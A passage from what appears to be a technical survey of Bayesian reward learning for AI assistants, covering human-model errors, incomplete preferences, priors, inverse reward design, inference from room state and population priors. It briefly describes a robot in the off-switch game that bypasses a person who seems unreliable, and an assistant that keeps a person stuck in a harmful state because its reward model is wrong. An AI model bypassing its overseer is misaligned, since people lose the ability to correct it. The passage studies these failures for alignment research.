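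They use a model with three states to show how harmful the confusion can be. A person spends most of their time in an ordinary state worth 0 per step. To reach a goal worth $M$, they must first pass through an unpleasant intermediate state worth −1. After one step at the goal, they return to the ordinary state, and each attempt to leave it succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$.

Suppose $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, and the assistant wrongly assigns the intermediate state a reward of 5. Going round the cycle takes 102 steps on average and yields a true reward of about 0.97 per step. The assistant calculates a reward of 1.03 per step for the cycle and 5 for staying in the intermediate state, so it stays there permanently. The person then gets −1 per step, the worst possible average.

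The mistake can come directly from a wrong human model. A common reward-learning method assumes that people compare short sequences of events only by the rewards within them. If people also consider what is likely to happen next, the method can attribute those future rewards to the present state. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the method learns each state's long-term value instead of its reward when people compare single steps from the same starting state and the comparisons connect all the states. The theorem about severe harm applies only to the three-state model, but they expect similar problems wherever a valuable goal is hard to revisit and it is easy to stay at an unpleasant step on the way to it.

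### People without complete preferences

All these models assume that the person has a definite ranking of outcomes, even if their behaviour hides it. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) objects that assuming a utility function already takes a position on what human values are like. The objection draws on Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A utility function gives every outcome a number, which implies that for any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equally good. If Berlin is right, neither is true of some pairs of outcomes, and there is no true $\theta$ for the assistant to find. Berlin's view is influential but contested, so the objection gives a reason to doubt the assumption but doesn't prove it false.

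*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) works out how an assistance game changes when a person can have several utility functions and may be unable to compare two options on which the functions disagree. For example, a person might rate tea 3 for taste and 8 for sleep, and coffee 6 for taste and 4 for sleep, so neither drink is better in both respects.

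If the person has to choose anyway, they might weigh taste against sleep slightly differently each day. Suppose the weight on taste varies around one half with a standard deviation of 0.1. They choose tea whenever that weight is below 4/7, which happens on about 76 per cent of afternoons. An assistant that assumes a single utility function would infer that the person slightly prefers tea and makes a mistake about one day in four.

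In the off-switch game, a confident robot bypasses a person who makes random errors, so an assistant can lose its reason to defer to someone who only appears unreliable. Benavoli and colleagues show that a rational person appears to make random errors when the designer forces them to compare incomparable options. They point out that developers usually collect preference data for language models this way, by requiring people to pick one of two answers.

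Their alternative lets people say that they cannot compare two options, and gives the assistant a prior over several utility functions. In a demonstration, their method recovered two utility functions from 100 simulated choices, up to changes of scale that leave the choices the same. The assistant then compares its actions on every utility function and rejects an action only if another dominates it. If the person is rational, no action dominates deferring to them, even when the assistant is certain of their preferences.

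This result is weaker than showing that deferring is best, because acting immediately may also be undominated. Spizzirri argues that such methods only postpone the problem. When the assistant has to act, it must weigh the values against each other, choose arbitrarily or ask the person. Asking every time is impractical for a system that makes many decisions.

Incomplete preferences also change what the assistant can learn by asking. If the person has a hidden ranking of the drinks, the answer "coffee today" is evidence about that ranking. If they cannot compare the drinks, the assistant learns what to make today, but it may wrongly make coffee tomorrow without asking if it treats the answer as evidence of a lasting preference.

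## Priors written by hand

With any human model, the assistant also needs a probability for each possible $\theta$ before it interacts with the person. The designer can write these probabilities by hand, as researchers did in most of the experiments described so far. The usual choices, such as equal probabilities or a bell curve, all involve assumptions about the person, even if they look modest. These assumptions become harder to defend as the task grows.

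### Lists, weights and curves

The simplest prior is a list of goals with a probability for each, like the eight recipes in the simulated kitchen. Such a list is easy to read and check for missing goals, but the number of goals multiplies with every detail a person might care about. If six guests can each have one of three plates, three glasses and three napkins, there are about 387 million ways to lay the table, too many for anyone to give each a considered probability.

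Instead of listing outcomes, a designer can use a weighted sum of features and put the prior on the weights:

$$R(s; \theta) = \theta_1 f_1(s) + \theta_2 f_2(s) + \cdots + \theta_k f_k(s)$$

In an example from *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, a robot crosses a room with a rug, and there is one weight each for staying off the rug, not getting dirty and reaching the goal. A new feature adds only one weight, whereas a new detail would have multiplied the length of the list. But the designer has to assume that no important feature is missing and that each feature contributes separately. A fork is worth less without a knife, for example, so the designer would need an extra feature for the pair. Twenty features have 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and the designer has to guess which of them matter.

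Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave every state its own reward and suggested several distributions for it:

| Prior on each state's reward | When they recommend it |
| --- | --- |
| Uniform between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$ | The designer knows nothing about the rewards |
| Gaussian (a normal distribution) or Laplacian (a sharper peak with heavier tails), centred on zero | Most states have almost no reward |
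| Beta, with peaks at both ends of the range | The task is to reach a goal |

A designer who does not want to choose $R_{\max}$ can give every real number equal weight. This prior is "improper" because its total weight is infinite. It has no average, so an assistant that has observed nothing cannot use it to calculate an expected reward.

The Gaussian and the Laplacian are recommended on the same grounds, but they treat strong preferences very differently. If both have the same standard deviation, the probability of a reward more than five standard deviations from zero is about one in 1.7 million under the Gaussian and one in 1,200 under the Laplacian. Strong preferences can matter a great deal. For example, a trace of peanut in a sauce hardly matters to most guests but could kill a few who are allergic. A designer who picks one of these priors for convenience is also choosing how much probability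 the robot assigns to such preferences.

The Beta prior fits large tasks badly. Ramachandran and Amir's version is symmetric and gives about 20 per cent of states rewards in the top tenth of the range. They wanted to describe tasks with a few valuable goal states, but in a task with 10,000 states, a robot with this prior would expect about 2,000 of them to be nearly as good as the best.

Most of these priors also treat the rewards of different states as independent, which Ramachandran and Amir justify by the principle of maximum entropy. If each reward is uniform between −1 and 1, the average over 10,000 states has a standard deviation of only about 0.006. The robot is therefore very uncertain about the reward of any single state, but almost certain that two long routes through different states have about the same average reward.

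In simulated adventure games, Ramachandran and Amir tested a prior that links the rewards of neighbouring states. For example, whether a door is locked no longer matters once the player has picked up the treasure. The learner recovered the rewards significantly more accurately with this prior than with a uniform or Gaussian one. The improvement came from knowledge of dungeons, and a designer would need different knowledge for each new kind of task.

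A method can imply a prior even when its designers don't state one. Ng and Russell did not mention a prior when they published their method in 2000, but Ramachandran and Amir prove that it picks the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior when the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known.

Some researchers use a Gaussian process, which doesn't require the reward to be a sum of contributions from each feature. It is a prior over functions in which the rewards of any finite set of situations have a joint normal distribution. A formula called a kernel determines how strongly the rewards of two situations are correlated. With one common kernel, two situations whose features differ by a distance $d$ have a correlation of $\exp(-d^2/2\ell^2)$, where the designer chooses the length $\ell$ or estimates it from data.

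Under this kernel, situations with similar features usually have similar rewards. If $\ell$ is 10 cm, the rewards for releasing a cup 2 cm inside the edge of a table and 2 cm beyond it have a correlation of 0.92, although the second cup falls to the floor. In a task with many features, most new situations are also far from anything the assistant has observed. Their rewards have a correlation close to zero with the evidence, so the assistant's estimates stay close to the prior mean.

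### Why a uniform prior is not neutral

A uniform prior seems to favour nothing, but a designer has to decide what it should be uniform over. Suppose a robot is clearing a table. It can save 3 minutes by carrying all the cups at once, at a 10 per cent added risk of breaking one. To the owner, a broken cup is as bad as losing $w$ minutes, so a single trip is better if $w$ is below 30. The robot does not know $w$, and three designers each give it a uniform prior over roughly the same range:

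| Uniform over | Range of $w$ | Average $w$ | Expected loss (minutes) | Robot's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $w$, the minutes a cup is worth | 0 to 100 | 50 | 5 | Two trips |
| The logarithm of $w$ | 0.1 to 100 | 14 | 1.4 | One trip |
| $1/w$, the cups a minute is worth | 0.1 to 100 | 0.7 | 0.07 | One trip |

The designer who uses $w$ itself gives a 90 per cent probability to cups being worth more than 10 minutes. The one who uses the logarithm considers a value between 10 and 100 minutes as likely as one between 0.1 and 1. Maximum entropy cannot be used to choose between these priors, because the maximum-entropy prior over a continuous quantity depends on how the designer measures that quantity.

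The robot's choice also depends on each prior's limits. If the prior on $w$ stopped at 50 minutes, the expected loss would be 2.5 minutes and the robot would make one trip. If the prior on the logarithm went up to 1,000 minutes, the expected loss would be 10.9 minutes and the robot would make two trips.

Lists of goals have the same problem. If a designer gives tea and coffee equal probabilities, tea gets one half. If the designer splits tea into black tea and tea with milk, and gives all three drinks equal probabilities, tea gets two-thirds in total.

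The disagreement matters less if the owner is around to answer a question. Learning $w$ before choosing is worth about 27 seconds under the uniform prior on $w$ and 29 seconds under the logarithmic one. Both robots would therefore ask if the question took less than about 27 seconds, and they would make the same choice once they knew $w$.

### Comparing stakes across reward functions

In the cup example, every candidate measured losses in minutes. An assistant that averages over reward functions needs a common unit like this, because it adds numbers from different functions. Behaviour often does not reveal the unit. Ramachandran and Amir note that multiplying a reward function by a positive constant leaves the best policy unchanged. Even a Boltzmann-rational person's choices reveal the unit only if the assistant already knows $\beta$.

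Suppose an assistant is 99 per cent sure that a guest wants dinner at seven, and gives a 1 per cent chance to eight. If the guest's reward is 1 for the preferred time and 0 for the other, serving dinner at seven has an expected reward of 0.99, compared with 0.01 for eight. Now suppose the designer happened to write the reward function for a guest who prefers eight in smaller units, so that dinner at eight gives that guest a reward of 200. A perfectly rational guest with this reward function would make the same choices as before. But the expected reward of serving dinner at eight is now 2, so the assistant chooses eight even though it is still 99 per cent sure the guest wants seven.

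Very unlikely hypotheses were harmless in the earlier discussion of support only because all rewards lay between −1 and 1. A designer can enforce a limit like this by rescaling every reward function so that its worst outcome is worth 0 and its best is worth 1. No unlikely hypothesis can then dominate the average. However, under the rescaled rewards, a guest with a peanut allergy has no more at stake in the menu than one who dislikes the taste of peanuts.

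Some preferences cannot be measured in any finite unit. Benavoli and colleagues propose giving lexical priority to one specific instruction, to shut down, meaning that no amount of success at the task can make up for disobeying it. If an assistant averaged over many candidate sets of preferences and one candidate gave some other concern the same priority, that concern would outweigh everything in the other candidates, however improbable that one candidate was.

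### The designer's stated reward as evidence

A designer can improve a hand-written prior before the assistant meets anyone by adding existing evidence. One source is the reward function that the designer would otherwise have told the assistant to maximise. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats this function as evidence of what the designer wants, valid for the environments the designer had in mind.

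On the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell gave the example of a company that fills a warehouse with mock living rooms and adjusts a robot's incentives until it tidies them well. The final incentives contain a lot of information about how people want their living rooms, but little about anything that was not in the warehouse.

Inverse reward design assumes that the designer chose the stated weights $\tilde\theta$ because they lead to good behaviour in the training environment $\tilde M$. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the total of each feature that a robot pursuing $\tilde\theta$ there would collect on average. If the true weights are $\theta$, the probability that the designer states $\tilde\theta$ is proportional to $\exp(\beta\,\theta\cdot\tilde\phi)$. This is the Boltzmann formula again, with stated reward functions in place of actions. Bayes' rule then gives

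$$P(\theta \mid \tilde\theta, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\,\theta\cdot\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(\theta)}\,P(\theta), \qquad \tilde Z(\theta) = \int \exp(\beta\,\theta\cdot\tilde\phi')\,d\tilde\theta'$$

where $\tilde\phi'$ is what the robot would have collected if the designer had stated $\tilde\theta'$ instead. The hand-written prior $P(\theta)$ remains in the formula, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) lists it among the things the method requires.

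The integral is hard to calculate because each alternative $\tilde\theta'$ requires solving a new planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either sample some alternatives or use a shortcut, in which the robot behaves as if it had watched $\beta$ demonstrations of the behaviour that the stated reward produces, with $\beta$ larger for a more reliable designer.

If the training environment contains no lava, the lava total is zero for the stated weights and for every alternative, so the lava weight cancels out of the formula. If the prior also treats the weights as independent, the robot updates its beliefs about grass and dirt but keeps its prior belief about lava, including its uncertainty, even if the stated reward includes a number for lava.

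Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid world where the designer wants the robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, but 5 per cent of the squares in the test maps were lava. The researchers counted how often the robot drove onto the lava.

- When the robot had a feature for lava, inverse reward design combined with cautious planning led it onto lava less often than taking the stated reward literally did.
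- In another version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed during training. In the test, lava looked like a target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The robot did better here too, by heading for a target that both sensors recognised.
- In a harder version, the robot had no feature for lava, only 50 raw measurements of each square. The results were about as good when the designer fitted the stated reward directly to these measurements. All the methods did much worse when the designer first trained a classifier to sort squares into the known kinds of terrain, because it could mistake lava for a target.

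These tests used simulated designers, and the model assumes that their errors follow a simple random pattern. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that future work should allow for systematic mistakes and involve real people. They also warn that the prior must cover something close to the true reward function. If the robot described terrain by its red, green and blue colour values, for example, probably no weighted sum of the three would represent what the designer wants. The stated reward is evidence only about the designer, whose preferences may differ from those of the person the robot helps.

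### Planning when a reward is unknown

Uncertainty about lava is not enough to make a robot avoid it. Suppose the short route to a target takes four steps and crosses one square of lava, while the way round takes ten. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, and the robot's belief about the lava weight is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so lava is as likely to be good as bad. The short route has an expected reward of −0.4 and the long one −1.0, so a robot that maximises expected reward crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that such a robot values anything the designer did not think about at its prior average.

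Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use risk-averse planning. The robot samples several weight vectors $\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_N$ from the posterior and picks the route $\xi$ that does best under the least favourable one:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\;\min_{i}\;\theta_i\cdot\phi(\xi)$$

where $\phi(\xi)$ is the total of each feature along the route. The lowest of ten sampled lava weights is typically about −1.5, so the worst case for the short route is about −1.9 and the robot goes round. In preliminary tests, the method was considerably more reliable when the robot took the worst case separately at each step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest a reason: when the robot judges a whole route at once, one sample has to contain the worst case for every kind of terrain.

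A better prior could have made the robot cautious without a special planning rule. If the prior had given lava a 10 per cent chance of being worth −10 and a 90 per cent chance of being worth 0, the short route would have had an expected reward of −1.4, and even a robot that maximised expected reward would have gone round the lava. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that he and his colleagues had used a Gaussian prior out of laziness, and should have looked for one that allowed for catastrophic failures. The interviewer pointed out that heavy tails on both sides would not help, since very good surprises would offset very bad ones. Hadfield-Menell agreed, and described risk aversion as a way to take such failures into account without specifying exactly how likely they are.

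Risk-averse planning brings back the problem of arbitrary constants, which made his first attempt fail. Suppose one sampled reward function values action A at 3 and action B at 1, and another values A at 0 and B at 1. The worst case is 0 for A and 1 for B, so the robot chooses B. Adding an arbitrary 5 to both values in the second function changes the worst case to 3 for A and leaves it at 1 for B, so the robot chooses A. Averaging would avoid this problem, because the constant raises both actions' averages equally.

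The robot's choice also depends on which reference point the designer uses to fix the constants. If the reference is action B, the robot finds that A is better than B by 2 under one sample and worse by 1 under the other, so it chooses B. If the reference is action A, the robot chooses A by the same reasoning. With only two actions, the robot chooses the reference action unless the other one is better under every sample.

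Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points. If the robot's starting position is always worth zero, a very uncertain robot tries to stay where it is. If the reference is the average outcome in training, the robot tries to reproduce what it would have done in training. The third reference point compares each route with all the other possible routes under the same reward function. The training average worked best, which they attribute to the similarity between the training and test maps. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) still lists comparison with a baseline among the ways to plan with this method, along with the two worst-case rules.

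A robot that plans this way avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, and they expect robots will need to ask the designer about whatever the stated reward did not specify.

### What an arranged room reveals

A robot can also learn about people's preferences from the place where it starts work, because the people who live or work there have usually left it in a state that suits them. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot whose owner, Alice, tells it to go to a purple door but forgets to mention the fragile vase in the way. Alice has been walking around the room without breaking the vase, so she probably cares about it.

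The robot observes the present state $s_0$ and asks how likely Alice would have been to produce it under each possible $\theta$:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{histories ending in } s_0} p(\text{history} \mid \theta)$$

Each history is a sequence of $T$ earlier states and actions. To calculate its probability, the robot assumes that Alice was Boltzmann-rational. Suppose someone who didn't care about the vase would have a 50% chance of breaking it each day, and someone who did care would never break it. After ten days, an intact vase is 1,024 times as likely if Alice cares about it. But if the vase stands in a corner where nobody walks, it would be intact either way, so the robot learns nothing about whether she cares.

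Shah and colleagues put a Gaussian prior on the feature weights and tested the method in several small grid worlds. They combined the inferred reward with a stated reward that left something out, and compared the resulting robot with three others. One followed the stated reward alone. Another also received a penalty for any change to the room's features. A third received a penalty for making states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing.

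| Task | Stated reward only | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost reachability | Inference from the room |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid a vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Avoid a vase and a moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Pick apples without being told to | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Keep the train supplied with batteries without being told to | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
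| Avoid a vase that was never in Alice's way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The robot with a penalty for change broke the toy train immediately, because a broken train stays in the same place. A robot that inferred Alice's preferences from the state of the room avoided this mistake, since Alice had let the train run. It could also work out tasks that nobody had mentioned. It inferred from two apples in a basket that Alice wanted apples picked, and from a missing battery that she wanted the train to keep running.

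The vase that was never in Alice's way shows the main weakness. The robot knew where she had started and that no sensible route from there passed the vase, so it gave the vase almost no weight and broke it. When Shah and colleagues replaced the known starting point with a uniform distribution over starting points, the robot considered routes on which Alice could have broken the vase. This broader prior over the past gave it a better estimate of her preferences, and it left the vase alone.

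The robot also needs to know roughly how long Alice has been acting. If it assumes only one or two steps, almost any goal could explain what it sees. If it assumes too many, it still learns what to avoid, but it underestimates what she wants done. For example, if it thinks she has picked only two apples in 100 steps, it will conclude that she doesn't care much about apples.

The method has other limits that would matter in a real home. It uses hand-written features, and the robot must know how the world works so that it can distinguish what people did from what would have happened anyway. The robot usually infers that things should stay as they are, which conflicts with almost any instruction to change something. Shah and colleagues tuned the balance between the inferred reward and the specified one by hand for all the methods. Some preferences also leave no trace of human effort. People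 want oxygen in the atmosphere, but they did not put it there, so the robot would not infer that they want it.

In an assistance game, the robot would need a whole distribution over $\theta$. The main algorithm produces only the single most probable value. Shah and colleagues also describe a version that samples from the posterior, but it is slower and its results are noisy.

*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) relaxes two of these requirements. The robot learns its features from data and samples possible histories by simulating backwards from the present state. The paper still concludes that the state of the environment cannot completely replace other information about what people want.

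## Priors estimated from the preferences of many people

A population prior is a prior over one person's preferences that a designer estimates from the preferences of many others. A designer who writes a prior by hand is often guessing at something they could measure. For example, a company with records of how thousands of households set their heating can estimate how warm people like their homes and how much their preferences differ. The assistant starts from what earlier people wanted and then updates on the new person's behaviour as usual.

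### One distribution behind many people

The usual model has three levels. Each person $m$ has their own reward parameters $\theta_m$. These come from a population distribution with parameters $\phi$, such as a mean and a spread. The designer does not know $\phi$ either, and so gives it a prior of its own, $\eta$, called a hyperprior:

$$\phi \sim \eta, \qquad \theta_m \sim P(\theta \mid \phi), \qquad a_m \sim \pi^H(a \mid \theta_m)$$

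Records $D$ of many people's behaviour $a_m$ narrow down $\phi$. The prior for the next person then averages over whatever uncertainty about $\phi$ remains:

$$P(\theta_{\text{new}} \mid D) = \int P(\theta_{\text{new}} \mid \phi)\, P(\phi \mid D)\, d\phi$$

The designer still writes the hyperprior by hand, but it matters less as the records grow. The human model $\pi^H$ matters as much as before, because the designer uses it to infer preferences from the recorded behaviour.

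Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, set out this model for inferring rewards from demonstrations. One way to use it, empirical Bayes, finds a single best estimate of the population distribution and treats it as known. They prefer hierarchical Bayes, which keeps a distribution over the possible population distributions.

The difference matters most when there are few people. Suppose a company has one thermostat reading from each of many homes, and the readings average 20 degrees with a variance of 6.25. The company knows that each reading differs from the person's preferred temperature by a random error with standard deviation 2, which accounts for a variance of 4. The other 2.25 comes from differences between people's preferences, which have a standard deviation of 1.5. With 1,000 homes, the company's estimate of the total variance is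 typically off by about 0.28. With ten homes it is off by about 2.9, which is more than the 2.25 the company is trying to measure. The company could easily conclude that everyone wants exactly 20 degrees, and under empirical Bayes an owner's readings would then have no effect on the estimate of what that owner wants.

### A thermostat with and without the statistics

Suppose the company has enough homes and gets the population right, with a mean $\mu$ of 20 and a standard deviation $\tau$ of 1.5. In a new home, the owner sets the dial to $x = 23$, and this signal has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 2. If both distributions are normal, the assistant's new estimate is

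$$\hat\theta = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(x - \mu)$$

The fraction is the weight the assistant gives to the owner's signal. A second assistant has a broad prior with the same mean and a standard deviation of 10.

| | Population prior | Broad prior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected squared error before any signal | 2.25 | 100 |
| Weight on the owner's signal | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| Estimate after a signal of 23 | 21.1 | 22.9 |
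| Expected squared error after one signal | 1.44 | 3.85 |
| True average squared error after one signal | 1.44 | 3.70 |

Suppose the owner finds being asked for a signal as unpleasant as a squared error of 1. The first assistant expects a signal to reduce its squared error by only 0.81, so it sets the heating to 20 without asking. The second expects a reduction of about 96, so it asks first, although it would also choose 20 without a signal.

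The last row of the table also shows that, for a typical member of this population, an assistant with the broad prior does worse after hearing from the owner than before. If the second assistant had stayed at 20, its true average error would have been 2.25. Its error is instead 3.70, because it treats the owner's noisy signal as almost exact.

Statisticians call this pull towards the population mean shrinkage. *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026) describes every method for estimating individual preferences from a little data per person as a form of shrinkage. When $\theta$ has several components, the estimate is a matrix-weighted average of the person's own data and the population mean, so data about one preference also informs the estimates of correlated ones. Suppose preferred day and night temperatures each have a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees across the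 population and a correlation of 0.8. An assistant that learns that its owner wants the days 3 degrees warmer than average can expect them to want the nights 2.4 degrees warmer than average, and the standard deviation of its belief about their preferred night temperature falls from 1.5 to 0.9 degrees.

### Someone who prefers 26 degrees

A person who prefers 26 degrees is four standard deviations above the mean. Under the population prior, only about one person in 32,000 prefers a temperature at least that high. The assistant therefore sets the heating 6 degrees too low and sees no reason to ask. When the person turns the dial up to 26, the assistant raises its estimate only to 22.2. Even if every later signal is also 26, the assistant needs nine signals in total to come within a degree of what the person wants, compared with one under the broad prior.

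A bell curve is a poor description of a population that contains distinct groups. Suppose 95 per cent of people have preferences around 20 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the other 5 per cent, who feel the cold, have preferences around 26 with a standard deviation of 1. A prior that mixes the two groups recovers much faster:

| Signals of 26 so far | Single bell curve | Mixture of two groups | Broad prior |
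| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20.0 | 20.3 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 22.2 | 24.1 | 25.8 |
| 2 | 23.2 | 25.5 | 25.9 |
| 4 | 24.2 | 25.9 | 25.9 |

After one signal, the assistant with the mixture assigns a 51 per cent probability to the person being in the smaller group, up from 5 per cent. Only a small part of the improvement comes from including the smaller group in the data. A single bell curve fitted to both groups would reach 23.1 degrees after one signal. People in the larger group lose almost nothing. The owner who set the dial to 23 would get 21.3 degrees instead of 21.1.

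The mixture also gives the assistant a reason to ask which group the person belongs to. The answer would reduce its expected squared error from 3.9 to 2.2, which outweighs the penalty of 1 for asking. However, the assistant can ask this only if the designer knows about the second group or has a method that can discover it.

### Finding groups in behaviour

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf gave each person a different reward function instead of sorting people into groups. The reward functions resemble one another because they come from the same distribution. Each demonstrator's reliability $\beta$ also comes from a population distribution, so the learner can use the demonstrations to estimate how reliably people act as well as what they want. In one simulation, the learner was given a single 50-step demonstration of each of 20 tasks. It found better policies than a learner with a fixed prior, and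 its advantage grew with the number of tasks. A learner that assumed one reward function for all the tasks slowly got worse as tasks were added. The test favoured the hierarchical learner because the simulated tasks came from the same kind of model that it assumed.

Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, sort demonstrations into groups without fixing the number of groups beforehand. If $M$ earlier demonstrations fall into groups of sizes $n_1, \ldots, n_K$ with reward parameters $\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_K$, the prior for a new demonstrator is

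$$P(\theta) = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + M}\,P_0(\theta) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{\alpha + M}\,\delta(\theta - \theta_k)$$

where $\delta$ puts all of a group's probability on that group's parameters. With $\alpha = 1$ and 99 earlier demonstrations, 90 in one group and 9 in another, the newcomer has a 90 per cent chance of belonging to the first group, 9 per cent of belonging to the second, and 1 per cent of wanting something new. In that last case, a hand-written prior $P_0$ takes over. The population prior therefore never rules out preferences that $P_0$ allows, although with a million demonstrations the share for newcomers would fall to one in a million.

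In a driving simulation, Choi and Kim created three drivers. Two liked to drive fast without collisions, one in the left lane and one in the right, and the third liked to drive slowly and hit other cars. The learner saw three demonstrations from each driver and then inferred the preferences behind a new one. Its loss, compared with the driver's own best policy, was between 0.30 and 0.32. A learner that used only the new demonstration had a loss of 0.41. An earlier clustering method did much worse than either, because it tended to settle on a bad grouping. It needed a maximum number of groups in advance, and its loss was 4.14 with the correct maximum of three and 0.82 with six.

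Choi and Kim also used 12 recordings of four styles of play in a Mario game. Their method grouped only one recording with the wrong style, although it split another style in two.

Groups are hard to tell apart when they behave alike. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) tests a version of this method on simulated demonstrators in a grid with coloured objects. The method scores 1 if it sorts the demonstrators perfectly by type and about 0 if it sorts them at random. With two types, it scored 1. With three types, it scored 0.58 on a grid that turned out to contain no blue objects, so the type that liked blue and disliked red could only avoid red. It scored 0.48 on a second grid with all the colours, where the demonstrators still took such similar routes that the method kept merging two of the types.

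The same thing could happen with heating. If the company has data only from freezing mornings, when everyone turns the dial up, it may never discover that some people want 26 degrees. Data from more homes would help only if it included situations where those people act differently from everyone else.

### Learning a good starting point

A neural network that turns camera images into rewards may have millions of parameters, too many for a designer to describe the population as a bell curve or a list of groups. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead learn a starting point for the network. From a starting point $\theta_0$, the learner adjusts the parameters to fit a few demonstrations $D_m$ of a new task:

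$$\theta_m = \theta_0 - \lambda\,\nabla L(\theta_0; D_m)$$

where $L$ measures how badly a reward function explains the demonstrations and $\lambda$ sets the size of the step. During training, the method searches for the $\theta_0$ from which this step leads to reward functions that explain other demonstrations of the same task. Starting at $\theta_0$ and taking only a few steps keeps the result close to $\theta_0$, which works roughly like a normal prior centred there. For simple linear models the correspondence is exact.

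Xu and colleagues trained the method on 1,004 tasks in simulated houses, such as picking up a cup and taking it to the bedroom. The learner then received five demonstrations of each new task. The success rates were:

| Starting point | New tasks in familiar houses | New tasks in unfamiliar houses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 65.4% | 76.5% |
| Trained on the average over all tasks | 60.8% | 73.3% |
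| Trained to adapt quickly | 77.3% | 82.6% |
| Trained to adapt quickly, before seeing any demonstration | 20.7% | 25.3% |

Starting from an average reward function worked worse than learning from scratch. A reward function that suits 1,004 tasks on average may suit none of them individually, and five demonstrations were not enough to correct it. Learning how the members of a population vary is therefore more useful than learning their average.

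Before any demonstrations, even the best starting point rarely succeeded. The thermostat did well without any evidence because most people want about the same temperature, but an assistant can't guess from statistics alone which object a person wants fetched. An assistant can act on a population prior sooner when people agree more. In a separate navigation test, learning from scratch caught up after about 20 demonstrations, so the prior mattered mainly when there were few demonstrations.

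### Moral dilemmas and chatbot users

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applies the hierarchical model to real people's answers on the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a driverless car with failed brakes should save. In the model, each respondent has a set of weights on features such as being young, being a doctor or crossing on a red light. The weights come from a normal distribution for the respondent's group, whose mean Kim and colleagues call the group norm.

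The researchers selected 10,000 respondents at random and drew groups of 4 to 128 people from them. The hierarchical model learned from eight of each person's choices and predicted the other five. Its predictions improved as the group grew, even though it saw no more choices from any one person. A model that treated each person separately did not improve. The hierarchical model also beat models that gave everyone the same weights, so information about the group and about individual differences both helped it predict choices.

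A standard reward model for a language model fits one reward function to comparisons from many people, even if their preferences differ. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) adds a short list of numbers $z$ for each user. One network infers a distribution over $z$ from a few of the user's comparisons, and another predicts rewards from the response and $z$. Training keeps the inferred distributions close to a shared prior over $z$, which represents the population.

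They tested the method on simulated users with different tastes, mostly on comparisons where the users disagreed. With models based on GPT-2, the accuracy was:

| Users | One reward model for everyone | Reward model with $z$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two rankings of pets, disagreements only | 63.3% | 100% |
| One prefers helpful answers, one honest answers | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| Four users with different criteria | 53.5% | 61.5% |

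The left-hand scores are low by design, because no single reward function can fit the answers of users who disagree on the same question. The drop from two users to four is more informative, because real populations have far more than four kinds of people. In simulated robot tasks, the method also selected which comparisons to ask about, and it reached the same performance with half as many.

Later methods differ mainly in what people share and how the system adapts to a new user. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) learns a common set of reward features from everyone, then freezes them and learns only the new user's weights. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) infers a distribution over such weights, with a mixture of bell curves as the prior, as in the second thermostat example.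 *One Adapts to Any* (2026) applies meta-learning to reward models, treating each user as a separate task. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) examines whether a single model can infer a new person's reward function from a few examples in its input. *PEBS* (2026) uses the simplest formula, adjusting a reward model for each rater with the same weight as the thermostat, $\tau^2/(\tau^2 + \sigma^2)$.

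### Who is in the sample

A population prior describes the people in the records, who may differ from the people the assistant will serve. By October 2017 the Moral Machine had more than three million respondents from over 180 countries, but they had all found the website and chosen to take part. More self-selected respondents would make the estimate more precise but not more representative.

The thermostat example shows roughly how much bias is tolerable. Suppose the assistant is used in a care home where people prefer 22 degrees on average. With the population prior, its average squared error after one signal is 3.1 instead of 1.4, which is still lower than the 3.7 of the broad prior. The population prior does worse than the broad prior only when its average is off by more than about 2.4 degrees. A moderately biased sample can therefore be better than none, provided that the assistant keeps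 learning from people's signals.

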